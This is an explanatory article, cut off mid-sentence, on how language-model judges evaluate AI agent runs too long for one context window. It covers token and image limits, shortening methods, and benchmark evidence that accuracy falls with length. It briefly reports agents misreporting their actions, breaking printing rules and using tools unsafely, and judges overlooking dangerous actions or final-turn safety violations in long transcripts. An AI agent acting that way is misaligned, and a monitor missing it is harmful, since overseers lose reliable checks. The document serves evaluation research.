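# Judging AI agent runs too long for one context: truncation, summaries, retrieval and judging in parts

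## Why does an agent's run overflow a judge's context?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by acting in an environment, such as a web browser, a desktop computer or a software project. The model receives the task and a view of the environment, writes reasoning and chooses an action. Software carries out the action and returns the result, which the model reads before choosing again. This loop continues until the model declares the task finished or runs out of turns. An observation is whatever the environment shows the agent, such as a tool's output, a log or a screenshot. A step is one action and the observation that goes with it. A trajectory is the ordered record of one run, including the task, reasoning, actions and observations.

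People can judge how an agent's run went, but they are slow. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built *OSWorld-Pro*, a benchmark of 305 desktop tasks, their annotators needed between 5 and 20 hours per task. Developers therefore often give the record of the run to a second language model, the judge, to read and return a verdict. But agents now work for hundreds of steps, and the record can be too long for the judge to take in, or to read well.

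### One run, step by step

In one OSWorld-Pro task, the agent works on an Oracle Linux desktop and has to fill a folder named "server" with a quarterly business review. It first makes a spreadsheet with revenue and expense data, formulas for the totals and a bar chart; then a written report with a table of contents and a summary table based on the spreadsheet; and then a presentation of at least five slides that reuses the chart. The benchmark splits this goal into 13 subgoals, which a judge can check one at a time. Researchers who study judging often call such requirements rubric criteria.

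At the first step, the screenshot shows a file manager with two folders. The agent reasons that it needs to open the one named "server" and outputs a line of code that double-clicks a point about a quarter of the way across the screen. A human annotator labeled the step as serving the first subgoal (creating the spreadsheet), judged that subgoal feasible, and marked the step as making progress without completing it. The next step adds another screenshot and another click.

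Each step in the stored record holds a 1920 by 1080 pixel screenshot, the agent's reasoning, a plain-language description of the action and the code. The runs average 55.1 steps and range from 5 to 149. About half the actions are single clicks, so many neighbouring screenshots probably differ by little more than an open menu.

Language models process input as tokens. A token of English text is a short word or a piece of a longer one, around four characters on average, and images also take up tokens. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take in during one call. The simplest way to judge a run, called whole-transcript judging, is to put the complete trajectory into a single call.

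### Success, error and harm

A judge may have to decide whether the run succeeded, where it went wrong, or whether anything harmful happened. These verdicts depend on different parts of the record.

Evidence of success tends to be near the end of the run, in the finished files and last screens, but some of it appears earlier. For example, the final slide of the presentation doesn't show whether the totals in the spreadsheet are formulas or numbers the agent typed in. That may be visible only in a screenshot from a hundred steps earlier, when the agent had the cell selected.

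To locate an error, a judge needs to see the sequence of steps. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a wrong answer may come from an observation the agent misread early on, and that error messages in the log are poor guides to the cause because agents often recover from a failed call by trying again. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 148 agent logs in which annotators marked the errors, includes two cases that show what a judge has to connect. In one, the agent wrote that it would now call a search agent, but its code only printed the task. The reasoning and the code each look fine alone, so the judge has to compare them. In the other, the agent printed an entire output although its instructions capped printing at 500 characters, so the judge needs both the rule at the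 top of the record and the much later step that broke it.

Harm can occur at any step, even in a run that succeeds. Phan and colleagues observe that a correct answer may hide unsafe tool use or a breach of policy, and the annotators for TRAIL accordingly scored each run's security separately from how well the agent followed its instructions. A single step can establish that an agent did something harmful, but ruling out harm requires checking every step, so each step removed from the record weakens a finding that nothing harmful happened. A judge that sees only the last ten screenshots might assess success tolerably well but be worthless as a check for harm.

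### Counting a judge's mistakes

Suppose that people have examined 100 runs and found that 40 succeeded and 60 failed. A judge then reads the same runs, with these (invented) results:

| | Judge passes the run | Judge fails the run | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Run succeeded | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Run failed | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

Precision is the share of the judge's passes that are right, 36 of 48 or 0.75. Recall is the share of successful runs that the judge passes, 36 of 40 or 0.90. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.82 here. The false positive rate is the share of failed runs that the judge passes, 12 of 60 or 20%. The false negative rate is the share of successful runs that the judge fails, 4 of 40 or 10%.

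F1 leaves out the 48 failed runs that the judge correctly failed. Macro-F1, which Wang and colleagues use, includes them by averaging the F1 for "pass" and the F1 for "fail". In the example, the F1 for "fail" is 0.86, so macro-F1 is 0.84.

Raw agreement in the table is 84%, but some of that is expected by chance. A judge that handed out 48 passes at random would agree with the human verdicts 50.4% of the time (0.48 × 0.40 + 0.52 × 0.60). Cohen's kappa rescales agreement so that 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, which gives this judge (0.84 − 0.504) / (1 − 0.504) = 0.68. A judge can hardly agree with people more closely than they agree with each other. Two people labelling OSWorld-Pro independently reached kappas of 0.940 on whether a step completed its subgoal and 0.847 on whether the subgoal was feasible.

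When the judge is looking for errors or harm, flagging a sound step or run is a false alarm, and failing to flag a faulty one is a miss. Some of these numbers are misleading when faults are rare. If 5 runs in 1,000 are harmful, a judge that never flags anything is right 99.5% of the time, but its kappa is 0. A judge that catches all five but also flags 5% of the harmless runs raises about 50 false alarms, so its precision is only about 9%.

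### How long the records are

The judge in OSWorld-Pro received an average of 144,566 input tokens per run, or about 2,600 per step over an average of 55.1 steps. At that rate, a run of 150 steps would take about 390,000 tokens. A 200,000-token window would fill at about 76 steps, and a million-token window at about 380. These figures are extrapolated from the average, and no run in the set had more than 149 steps. An agent that reasons at greater length would fill the window sooner.

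Screenshots account for nearly all of the run's tokens. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 models did the judging, divides an image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels and counts each as 1.2 tokens. A full screenshot therefore needs 60 × 34 = 2,040 patches, or 2,448 tokens. That leaves fewer than 200 tokens per step for the reasoning, the action and a share of the judge's instructions, so one screenshot uses about as many tokens as the text of fourteen steps. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, gives a similar figure of 2,691 tokens for the same screenshot on recent Claude models. Older Claude models first shrink it to 1456 by 819 pixels and use 1,560 tokens, which makes small print somewhat harder to read.

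Runs without screenshots can be even longer. The table compares the two collections of text logs. The token counts for Deshpande and colleagues are for the raw log files, measured with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 tokenizer.

| Runs | Unit | Shortest | Mean | Longest |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deshpande and colleagues: questions that need web search | tokens | 20,940 | 286,850 | 7,500,000 |
| Deshpande and colleagues: bug fixes in software projects | tokens | 120,400 | 616,920 | 2,050,000 |
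| Phan and colleagues: Magentic-One, a team of cooperating agents | characters | 9,185 | 82,607 | 360,899 |
| Phan and colleagues: simulated retail customer service | characters | 20,009 | 35,870 | 76,475 |

The average bug-fixing log is three times the size of a 200,000-token window. Three of the eight models that Deshpande and colleagues tried as judges (o1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) had windows too small for the bug-fixing half of the data. The longest search log would fill a million-token window seven times over. The Magentic-One runs are far smaller. The longest is about 90,000 tokens, assuming four characters a token, and fits in any of these windows, so the reason to shorten such runs has to be cost or accuracy.

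The number of steps explains little of this spread. The bug-fixing logs average only about 33 spans (log entries for single operations, such as a call to a model or a tool), but each span averages nearly 19,000 tokens, seven times the OSWorld-Pro figure for a step that includes a screenshot. Repetition is probably part of the reason, because tracing software commonly stores the full input of every model call, including the whole conversation up to that point. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a run of 30 steps is 30,000 tokens long as a plain trajectory, but a log that repeats the history at every call holds 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 30,000 = 465,000. The size of such a log grows with the square of the number of steps, so it is worth checking how much of the log is repeated history before concluding that the run is too long for a judge.

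### Three different limits

The context window is the limit people usually have in mind. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, everything in the request counts towards it, including tool definitions and images, as do the model's answer and any reasoning before it. The trajectory therefore can't fill a judge's whole window. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 may be input. That is room for about 350 steps at the OSWorld-Pro rate. Claude Fable 5 has a million-token window, and Google Cloud's *Long context* gives the same size as standard for Gemini. If the input alone exceeds the window, Claude's interface rejects the request with an error.

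Providers also limit the number and size of images in a request, and a run can reach these limits well before it fills the context window. OpenAI accepts up to 1,500 images and 512 MB per request. Anthropic accepts 600 images, or 100 for models with a 200,000-token window, and if a request has more than 20, it rejects any image over a stricter pixel limit. Google's *Image understanding* lists a limit of 3,600 images, but only 20 MB in total if the images are sent in the request itself; larger sets must be uploaded separately.

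Older Claude models reach their limit of 100 images before the context window is full, since 100 screenshots at 1,560 tokens each use 156,000 tokens. Large screenshot files may reach the request size limit first. Wang and colleagues report that their requests, with up to hundreds of screenshots, needed 500 MB. Only the GPT-5.6 models accepted them. Claude, Gemini and open models returned errors about the payload size, the number of images or the context window. If 500 MB was the size of the longest run, which had 149 screenshots, each screenshot took a little over 3 MB. At that size, OpenAI's request limit would stop a run at about 150 steps, less than half of what the context window allows, and Google's 20 MB limit would allow about six screenshots. Compression lets more screenshots fit, though Anthropic warns that heavy compression can make text in an image hard to read.

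The remaining limit is the length at which the judge's accuracy falls, which no provider lists in its tables. Anthropic tells developers that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, an effect it calls "context rot". Google Cloud advertises near-perfect retrieval, above 99%, for Gemini's long window. Both can be true because retrieval means finding something in the text, whereas a judge often has to connect an instruction, a misreading and a consequence that are many steps apart. Where the decline begins presumably depends on the model and the kind of verdict. A request that exceeds one of the other limits returns an error, but a judge that has read a long transcript badly still returns a verdict in the usual form.

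Developers can have a financial reason to shorten a record before it reaches any of these limits. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens, and the rate doubles for the whole request once the input passes 272,000 tokens, or about 104 OSWorld-Pro steps. Reading the average run would cost about $1.45. A run of 150 steps is 2.7 times as long and would cost nearly $8 at the doubled rate.

### Ways to shorten or divide the record

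- Truncation drops part of the trajectory by position or length, for example everything before the last twenty steps, without looking at the content.
- Rule-based compaction shortens a log with fixed procedures such as removing repeats, and Phan and colleagues use it to fit every run into 50,000 characters.
- Screenshot selection gives the judge some of the images and leaves out the rest.
- Captioning replaces each screenshot with a text description that a model has written.
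- Summarizing replaces the original text of one or more steps with a model's account of them.
- Judging in parts means giving separate verdicts on steps or segments and combining them into one verdict for the run.
- Lookup keeps the full trajectory in storage and gives the judge search or reading tools with which to fetch the pieces it wants.

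## Does a judge get worse as the transcript gets longer?

Judges usually do worse on long runs than on short ones, and the drop is largest when they have to name the exact step where a run went wrong. It is less clear how much of the drop comes from length itself, because long runs tend to be harder to judge for other reasons too, and some scores would fall with length even if the judge guessed. However, one judge from 2026 reads whole runs of up to 149 screenshots and is nearly as accurate as people at judging whether the agent completed its subgoals.

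### Naming the step that went wrong

Who&When is a collection of 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked judges to name the agent responsible for each failure and the step at which it made the decisive error. An agent's action is a decisive error if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would turn the failed run into a success. If a run has several such errors, the earliest counts. Three experts labelled the failures by reading the logs. It took them 84 hours, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers, so even an excellent judge would probably disagree with some of the labels.

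The main judge was GPT-4o (2024), which worked through the logs in three ways:

- All at once: the judge gets the complete log in one call and names the agent and the step.
- Step by step: the judge sees the log one step at a time and stops at the first step it considers a mistake.
- Binary search: the judge reads the log and says which half contains the mistake, then gets that half and repeats until one step is left.

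The table averages the results with and without the correct answer to the agents' task. The short runs have at most 10 steps, and the longer ones, which come from Magentic-One, have 5 to 130.

| Procedure | Right agent, short runs | Right agent, longer runs | Right step, short runs | Right step, longer runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Guessing at random | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 52.7% | 54.3% | 13.0% | 4.4% |
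| Step by step | 30.6% | 33.6% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Binary search | 37.1% | 44.0% | 20.3% | 6.9% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak result for steps to the difficulty of retrieving a detail from a long context. But GPT-4o seems to have been bad at this task at any length. The all-at-once judge did worse than guessing on short runs of ten steps or fewer, and even the Magentic-One logs took only about 17,000 tokens per call, a small part of GPT-4o's 128,000-token window.

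Zhang and colleagues sorted the Magentic-One runs by length into five levels (5–17, 19–29, 31–49, 51–91 and 93–130 steps). All three procedures got worse from level to level, more so at naming the step than at naming the agent. On the longest runs, their accuracy in naming the step was close to 0%.

A judge that guessed at random would show much the same decline, because a random guess is right 6% to 20% of the time in a run of 5 to 17 steps and about 1% of the time in a run of 93 to 130. The groups are also small. The percentages imply about 58 Magentic-One runs, or a dozen per level, and a judge that is right 5% of the time would score zero on a dozen runs more often than not.

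The step-by-step judge declined most steeply, although it never had to search a whole log at once. It stops at the first step it flags, so the chance that it stops at a false alarm grows with the length of the log. If it wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, it has a 60% chance of getting past ten of them and a 5% chance of getting past sixty.

Requiring the exact step is also a strict test. If an answer within five steps of the right one counts, the all-at-once judge was right in 43.1% of the Magentic-One runs, ahead of binary search (36.2%) and step by step (33.6%). Some of that is luck, since up to 11 steps now count as correct. Still, a judge that gets close may be useful to a developer who is going to read the log around the flagged step anyway. Zhang and colleagues also tried having the all-at-once judge name the agent and the step-by-step judge then check only that agent's steps. This combination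 found the exact step in 12.3% of runs and used almost nine times as many tokens as judging all at once.

The reasoning models of the time helped little. When given the whole transcript at once, o1 (2024) identified the right step in 10.3% of the Magentic-One runs and DeepSeek R1 (2025) in 3.5%.

Newer models do much better, but their accuracy still falls with length. The method in *DeFA* (2026) follows dependencies between steps and makes about nine calls per run. With GLM-5.2 (2026) as the judge, it names the exact step in 52.7% of Who&When runs. Its accuracy is 45.8% on runs of 11 to 32 steps and 17.2% on runs of 33 to 130, where a random guess would be right 1% to 3% of the time. Another method, in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), holds up relatively well at naming the step across six length tiers, but is less accurate at naming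 the agent in some of the longer runs. One explanation in the paper is that a method built around a particular structure misses failures that don't fit it.

The labels have improved as well. *ReCast* (2026) describes a successor, Who&When Pro, with 12,326 failed runs. Its makers inserted one controlled error into each of a set of successful runs and kept only the cases in which the error caused failure, so the decisive step is known in advance. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out Who&When Pro's single-agent runs because judges now get nearly all of them right. This is progress, but it may be weak evidence about very long runs. DeFA's method scores 80.3% on Pro overall and 67.6% on runs of 6 to 8 steps. Since accuracy generally falls with length, many of the runs are presumably shorter than that.

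### Logs that don't fit

In TRAIL, Deshpande and colleagues gave eight models from 2024 and 2025 a harder task. The judge had to list every error in a log, assign each to one of more than twenty categories, and identify the span where it occurred. Annotators had found 841 errors in the 148 logs. "Joint accuracy" counts an error only if the judge gets both its category and its location right.

The best judge, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), had a joint accuracy of 18.3% on the web-search logs and 5.0% on the bug-fixing logs. GPT-4.1 (2025), which also has a million-token window, scored 2.8% and 0%. Among the models whose windows were too small for the bug-fixing logs, o3 (2025) scored 9.2% on the web-search logs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) scored 4.7%, and o1 scored 1.3%.

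Deshpande and colleagues don't report what share of the logs exceeded each model's context window. The average search log is too long for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's window, but a few very large logs raise that average, so many search logs did fit.

They did measure how score varies with length, and longer logs had lower scores on all three measures:

| Correlation with log length | Location accuracy | Joint accuracy | Category F1 |
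|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pearson (how close to a straight line) | −0.38 | −0.29 | −0.30 |
| Spearman (using ranks only) | −0.51 | −0.35 | −0.23 |

These relationships are moderate. Squaring the Pearson figures shows that a straight-line effect of length would account for about 14% of the variation for location and 9% for the other two. Some of that may be due to logs overflowing the context window, not to the judge reading long logs badly, because the longest search log doesn't fit even in a million-token window.

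Comparing the two halves of TRAIL doesn't isolate the effect of length either. Different agents produced them while doing different work, and the bug-fixing logs contain about eight errors each, compared with about five in the search logs. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) points out that the bug-fixing logs also involve more tool calls per task.

Some details in TRAIL suggest that a judge reading a long log misses errors when the relevant parts are far apart. Nearly every model had an F1 of zero on "context handling failures", which include the agent ignoring the 500-character cap on printing, where the rule and the breach are far apart. Overall ratings may hold up better. Gemini 2.5 Pro located 54.6% of errors in the search logs and only 23.8% in the bug-fixing logs, but its overall ratings correlated better with people's on the bug-fixing logs (0.82 against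 0.46). This is weak evidence, because there are only about 30 bug-fixing logs and the ratings of Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) showed the opposite pattern.

On the same search logs, o3 located 33.1% of the errors at low reasoning effort and 53.5% at high effort. Deshpande and colleagues' figures therefore reflect reasoning effort as well as log length.

### A judge that reads whole runs well

The strongest evidence that a judge can read a long run comes from OSWorld-Pro, published in September 2026. Wang and colleagues put the complete trajectory into one call, followed by the list of subgoals. The judge labels each step's subgoal, feasibility, progress and completion, as the human annotators did.

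GPT-5.6-Sol (2026), at its highest reasoning setting, compares with people as follows:

| What the judge has to decide | Measure | GPT-5.6-Sol | People |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Did the agent complete this subgoal by the end? | share right | 94.1% | 95.6% |
| Which subgoal is this step for? | macro-F1 | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Is that subgoal feasible? | macro-F1 | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Does this step make progress? | macro-F1 | 74.7 | 94.1 |
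| Does this step complete the subgoal? | macro-F1 | 94.3 | 97.6 |

Agents completed 65.3% of the subgoals, so a judge that always answered "completed" would be right 65.3% of the time. If the judge and the people each mark about that share as completed, Cohen's kappa is roughly 0.87 for GPT-5.6-Sol and 0.90 for people, a small gap. The average input was more than eight times as long as the one given to GPT-4o for Who&When.

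The result on feasibility is much worse, but length is probably not the main reason. With its reasoning turned off, the same model scored higher on feasibility (67.5) from the same input. The judge became more optimistic about what the agent could still achieve as it reasoned more. People marked 15.3% of the labels "not feasible", compared with 9.7% for the judge without reasoning and 5.1% at its highest reasoning setting. Wang and colleagues suspect that the question is subjective, since a menu option can look unavailable until someone opens the right submenu. That can explain only part of the gap, because people answering the same question reached 91.6. Feasibility may also be harder to judge because it requires weighing a whole series of failed attempts, while a single screenshot often shows whether a subgoal is complete.

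Reasoning at the highest setting raised the share of subgoals whose completion was judged correctly from 83.8% to 94.1%. The estimated cost of judging all the runs rose only from $189 to $250, because most of the money goes on input. A developer who can afford to send the whole run should probably also pay for the reasoning.

OSWorld-Pro also gives its judge a lot of help with a long record. The subgoals come in order, and the judge may assign each step only to the current subgoal or the next one. A marker on each screenshot shows where the agent clicked. Because the judge must label every step, it can't easily skip the middle. A judge that gets a raw log and the question "did anything go wrong?" has none of this help. The scores also pool runs of 5 to 149 steps, so a decline among the longest runs might not show.

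#### From hundreds of calls to one

Wang and colleagues settled on a single call after trying two other designs. In the first, they showed the judge one screenshot with the reasoning and action, and asked whether that step targeted a particular subgoal. If it did, they used further calls to ask about feasibility, progress and completion. They repeated this for every combination of step and subgoal, so with k steps and m subgoals, the first question alone takes k × m calls, or about 500 for an average run. The calls can all run in parallel, but none of them uses the order of the subgoals.

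Their second design cut the number of calls to k by making one call per step, and gave the judge the subgoals that earlier steps had targeted. But each call needed the answers from earlier calls, so the calls had to run one after another and a verdict took much longer.

They then noticed that the judge was mostly reusing information from earlier calls, and put all the steps into one call. They describe the number of calls and the delay for each design, but report no accuracy for the two they abandoned. The change therefore shows that one call is more convenient, but not that a judge is more accurate reading everything at once than reading step by step.

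Only the GPT-5.6 models accepted requests of this size, so the experiment also can't show whether Claude or Gemini would have read the runs equally well. Luna (2026), the smallest GPT-5.6 model, judged 91.2% of subgoals correctly at its highest reasoning setting and cost about a sixteenth as much as Sol.

### Long runs are also harder runs

Suppose a judge is right on 90% of ten-step runs and 60% of hundred-step runs. The longer text might cause the drop, but the hundred-step runs might also involve harder tasks, subtler errors or more ambiguous endings, which would make them difficult to judge at any length.

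In agents' own results, length and difficulty go together. *WorldBench* (2026) sorts 1,600 task executions for each of nine models by the number of actions. Success becomes less common as runs get longer, especially beyond the usual length of a successful run, and weaker models more often keep acting without reaching a valid result. Long runs therefore include a larger share of failures than short ones, so a judge that tends to pass runs will look worse on them even if it reads the whole transcript.

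In OSWorld-Pro, the agents took an average of 6.2 steps on subgoals they completed and 18.8 on infeasible subgoals they attempted. Infeasible subgoals make runs longer, and GPT-5.6-Sol judges feasibility badly. If its accuracy does fall on long runs, this could be why.

A benchmark can, by design, mix transcript length with other sources of difficulty. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) divides 1,000 runs into easy and hard cases, and the easy ones typically have more direct evidence of the error, shorter trajectories or fewer distracting passages. A lower score on the hard cases could come from any of these differences.

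The measure can also exaggerate the effect of length. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) compares judges' results on the longest quarter of runs with their overall results. Accuracy on individual steps was 3.8 to 13.5 points lower, and accuracy in finding the first error was 10.8 to 21.7 points lower. Even a judge that reads long runs as carefully as short ones would be expected to lose more accuracy on the first error, because it has to accept every sound step before the error as well as recognize the error. One of the models tested, a version of Gemini available by March 2026, lost a lot of accuracy on the long runs when it didn't use reasoning but stayed fairly stable when it did.

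Accuracy is easier to compare across transcript lengths when a judge picks the better of two runs, because a guess is right half the time at any length. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) uses such comparisons. Accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens and fell sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. The judges that compared two complete runs in one prompt declined most, probably because they had twice as much to read.

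A judge that remembered nothing would get half the answers right, so forgetting alone can't explain a score below chance. Something in the long pairs must have led these judges to prefer the worse run. Accuracy was also low for runs with few turns, and highest for those of medium length, so something other than length must have made the short pairs difficult.

### Changing only the length

A researcher can isolate the effect of length by taking a run with a known verdict, adding ordinary steps that don't affect the verdict, and having the judge evaluate the run again. Any change in accuracy then comes from the added steps.

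A multiple-choice experiment shows why such a control is useful. Models did worse when they had to choose among 100 options, and *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) tests whether the longer prompt was the cause. The experimenters kept the question and options the same and added irrelevant prose, symbols or numbered lists. Length was not a general bottleneck, although some models were sensitive to it, and English text was especially harmful. The kind of padding therefore matters when testing a judge. Twenty plausible file edits would be a fairer test than a block of symbols, which a judge could easily skip in an agent's log.

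*BabelJudge* (2026) adds worthless steps to agents' runs to test whether judges prefer the longer of two runs. A judge could read both runs perfectly and still have this bias, so padding a run doesn't automatically test how well a judge reads it.

Frontier models from early 2026 miss dangerous actions more often in very long coding transcripts than in short ones, which is evidence that length alone makes a judge worse.

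A related experiment varies how much an agent has to read. Zeng, Huang and He (2026), in *LOCA-bench*, kept the tasks fixed and enlarged the files, mailboxes and databases that the agents had to work with. Their lengths refer to the information in the environment, in tokens:

| Agent's model | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 96.0% | 84.0% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
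| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning (2025) | 72.0% | 60.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | 64.0% | 40.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |

These losses are large, but they overstate how much worse a judge would get. As the environments grew, the agents didn't increase their exploration in proportion, so they never saw some of the information they needed. A judge given the whole transcript has all of it in context from the start. Claude Opus 4.5 also had a window of only 200,000 tokens, and once a run exceeded that, Zeng and colleagues dropped the earliest part.

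#### Evidence from reading documents

Answering questions about documents is closer to what a judge does. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 26 open-weight models on documents made by putting invented facts from a database into templates, so every question had a known answer. When the documents grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the median drop in score was 10.4 percentage points. DeepSeek V3.1 (2025) fell from 95.5% to 90.5%, and Llama 3.3 70B (2024) from 66.6% to 38.4%. Only one model improved, a tiny one that did badly at both lengths.

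Models that scored well at one length did not always score well at the next. GLM 4.6 (2025) scored 93.3% at 32,000 tokens, 85.8% at 128,000 and 37.7% at 200,000. The best of the 11 models tested at all three lengths, Qwen3 Next 80B (2025), fell from 93.9% to 87.9% and then 82.7%. So a developer who has checked a judge on medium-sized runs still doesn't know how well it will do near the limit of its context window.

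This experiment controls the material far better than a comparison of short and long agent runs, but length isn't the only thing that varies. The longer inputs contain more documents, so questions that require a count or total across documents also involve more documents. Scores fell most on those questions. Between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B (2025) fell from 93.1% to 60.7% on them, but only from 92.9% to 81.7% on questions about a single document.

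There are other reasons not to assume that judges would lose the same 10.4 points. Roig's models are all open-weight models from 2025 or earlier, and developers can now choose much stronger ones. Unlike the text Roig's models were given, a trajectory has steps that depend on one another, which could make the loss larger. But a judge with an ordered list of subgoals has help that Roig's models lacked.

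One part of his test does closely resemble judging. Some questions were about people or things that appear nowhere in the documents, and the right response was to say so. Roig found that GLM 4.6 invented an answer to 7% of these questions at 32,000 tokens and to 72% at 200,000. A judge would make the equivalent mistake if it credited the agent with a check it never ran.

#### How a newer judge compares

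The most encouraging recent result is in *To Jev or Not to Jev* (November 2026), where judges read a long context and chose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 was right about 81% of the time at every length from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. A small specialized judge started at 78.0%, but lost about 20 points by 8,000 tokens and fell to 44.4% at 64,000. So two judges with similar accuracy on short inputs can differ widely on longer ones.

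The items differed at each length rather than being padded copies of the same ones, and the longest group had only 17. Even 64,000 tokens is less than half the average OSWorld-Pro run. The result is consistent with GPT-5.6-Sol's good record on OSWorld-Pro, but it doesn't show what happens at 300,000 tokens.

In the same experiment, requests that overflowed a judge's context window were rejected and counted against its accuracy, which made two judges with 32,000-token windows look worse at judging than they were. Their overall accuracies were about 46%, which looks like guessing, but they were right 73.8% and 70.4% of the time on the items they could accept. Comparisons of judges on long runs should report rejected requests separately from wrong answers.

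### Where the evidence sits

One transcript can be harder to judge than another of the same length because of where the important step is. Roig cites earlier research on the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models have trouble using information from the middle of a long input.

A weakness in that part of the transcript is a problem for judging agents' logs. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that in TRAIL, the faulty step is on average 53% of the way through a search log and 26% of the way through a bug-fixing log. A GPT-4o judge that received the name, status and attributes of each step never picked the exact one, and came within two steps in only 18% of the logs. Always picking the middle step was exactly right in 10% of the search logs and 3% of the bug-fixing logs. GPT-4o is an old model and it received a reduced version of each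 log, so the result doesn't establish that the faulty step's position caused the misses.

Judges can also mishandle evidence at the very end of a transcript. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, judges often failed to penalize a safety violation in the last turn if a long series of helpful, harmless turns came before it. They may well have read the violation and let the agent's good record outweigh it, in which case better recall of the middle of the transcript wouldn't help.

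Position also complicates any comparison between a full record and a shortened one. Cutting the first hundred steps of a run gives the judge less to read, but it also moves steps from the middle of the input to the beginning. If the verdict improves, either change could be the cause.

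## How can one measure what a shortened record loses?

Losing evidence can only hurt a perfect judge, but a real judge often finds a shorter record easier to read, so its accuracy may rise even when the record has lost something important. To see how shortening affected the verdicts, a developer can have the same judge read the same runs in full and shortened form and check which verdicts change.

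### What shortening can't do

Let Y be the true label of a run (say, success or failure), T its trajectory and f(T) the shortened record. The mutual information I(Y; T) is the amount, in bits, by which knowing T reduces uncertainty about Y. The data processing inequality guarantees that

I(Y; f(T)) ≤ I(Y; T)

Processing a trajectory can't increase the information it contains about the label. This applies to truncation, captions and model-written summaries, as long as they use no information about the run beyond the trajectory. Intuitively, a perfect judge with the full trajectory could always shorten it itself, so it gains nothing when someone else does the shortening. If a successful run and a failed run shorten to the same text, no judge reading only that text can tell them apart.

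Real judges are different because they can't use everything in front of them. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. If the encryption key is public, then with unlimited computation the encrypted text reveals as much as the plain text, but any actual reader does better with the plain text. They therefore define information relative to a set V of predictors that the reader is able to use:

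I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V is the lowest average prediction error (log loss) that any predictor in V can reach, without X in the first term and with X in the second. Decrypting the message raises the difference between the two terms, and a good summary of a long run might too. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this doesn't break the inequality, because the processing only makes existing information more usable.

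The inequality does not limit a judge that gets information from outside T, for example by opening the spreadsheet the agent saved. *OpenComputer* (2026) compares two ways of checking 120 completed desktop tasks against the same checklists. A program that inspected the state of the applications agreed with human verdicts on 113 tasks, and a language model that read the trajectory agreed on 95. The model often saw only a narrow part of a terminal window and had to infer the rest. A better way of shortening the trajectory would not have supplied what was outside the window.

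### Lost evidence and easier reading

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge is right on 85% of full records. Shortening removes the decisive evidence from 20% of the runs, so the judge can only guess on those and gets half of them right. The other 80% become easier to judge, and it gets 95% of those right. Its accuracy is now 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%. If the original 85% applied equally to both groups, the one-point gain is 8 points from easier reading minus 7 points from lost evidence. A perfect judge would have dropped from 100% to 90%.

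A third version of the record can separate the two effects. The developer takes the shortened record and pads it back to its original length with irrelevant steps. If A is the judge's accuracy, then

A(short) − A(full) = [A(padded) − A(full)] + [A(short) − A(padded)]

The first bracket compares records of equal length, so it measures the effect of losing evidence. The second holds the evidence constant and measures the effect of length, as the padding experiments described earlier do. The split is approximate because the kind of padding also matters.

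Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, made the second kind of comparison on ordinary test questions. They put irrelevant text between the evidence and the question, and separately checked whether the model could recite both word for word. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B (2024) could recite both for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than on the short versions. With 30,000 tokens of blank space as the padding, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on school mathematics problems, while a Gemini model gained 6.2. The benefit of shortening therefore has to be measured for each judge, and these models are too old to be a good guide to current ones.

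### The paired test

The basic test needs only the full and shortened records of a set of labelled runs. The judge's model, instructions and settings stay the same. In this invented example there are 200 runs:

| | Right on shortened record | Wrong on shortened record | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right on full record | 146 | 14 | 160 |
| Wrong on full record | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Total | 164 | 36 | 200 |

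Accuracy rises from 80% to 82%, a net gain of four verdicts. But 32 verdicts changed, and 14 of those had been correct with the full record. A developer should read those 14 runs. If they all involve, for example, an error message that the shortening removed, the shortening method needs fixing even though overall accuracy rose.

McNemar's test asks whether the gain could be chance. It ignores the 168 runs on which the outcome stayed the same and compares the 18 "fixes" with the 14 "breaks", as *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) calls them. If shortening made no difference on average, each changed verdict would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 14 is

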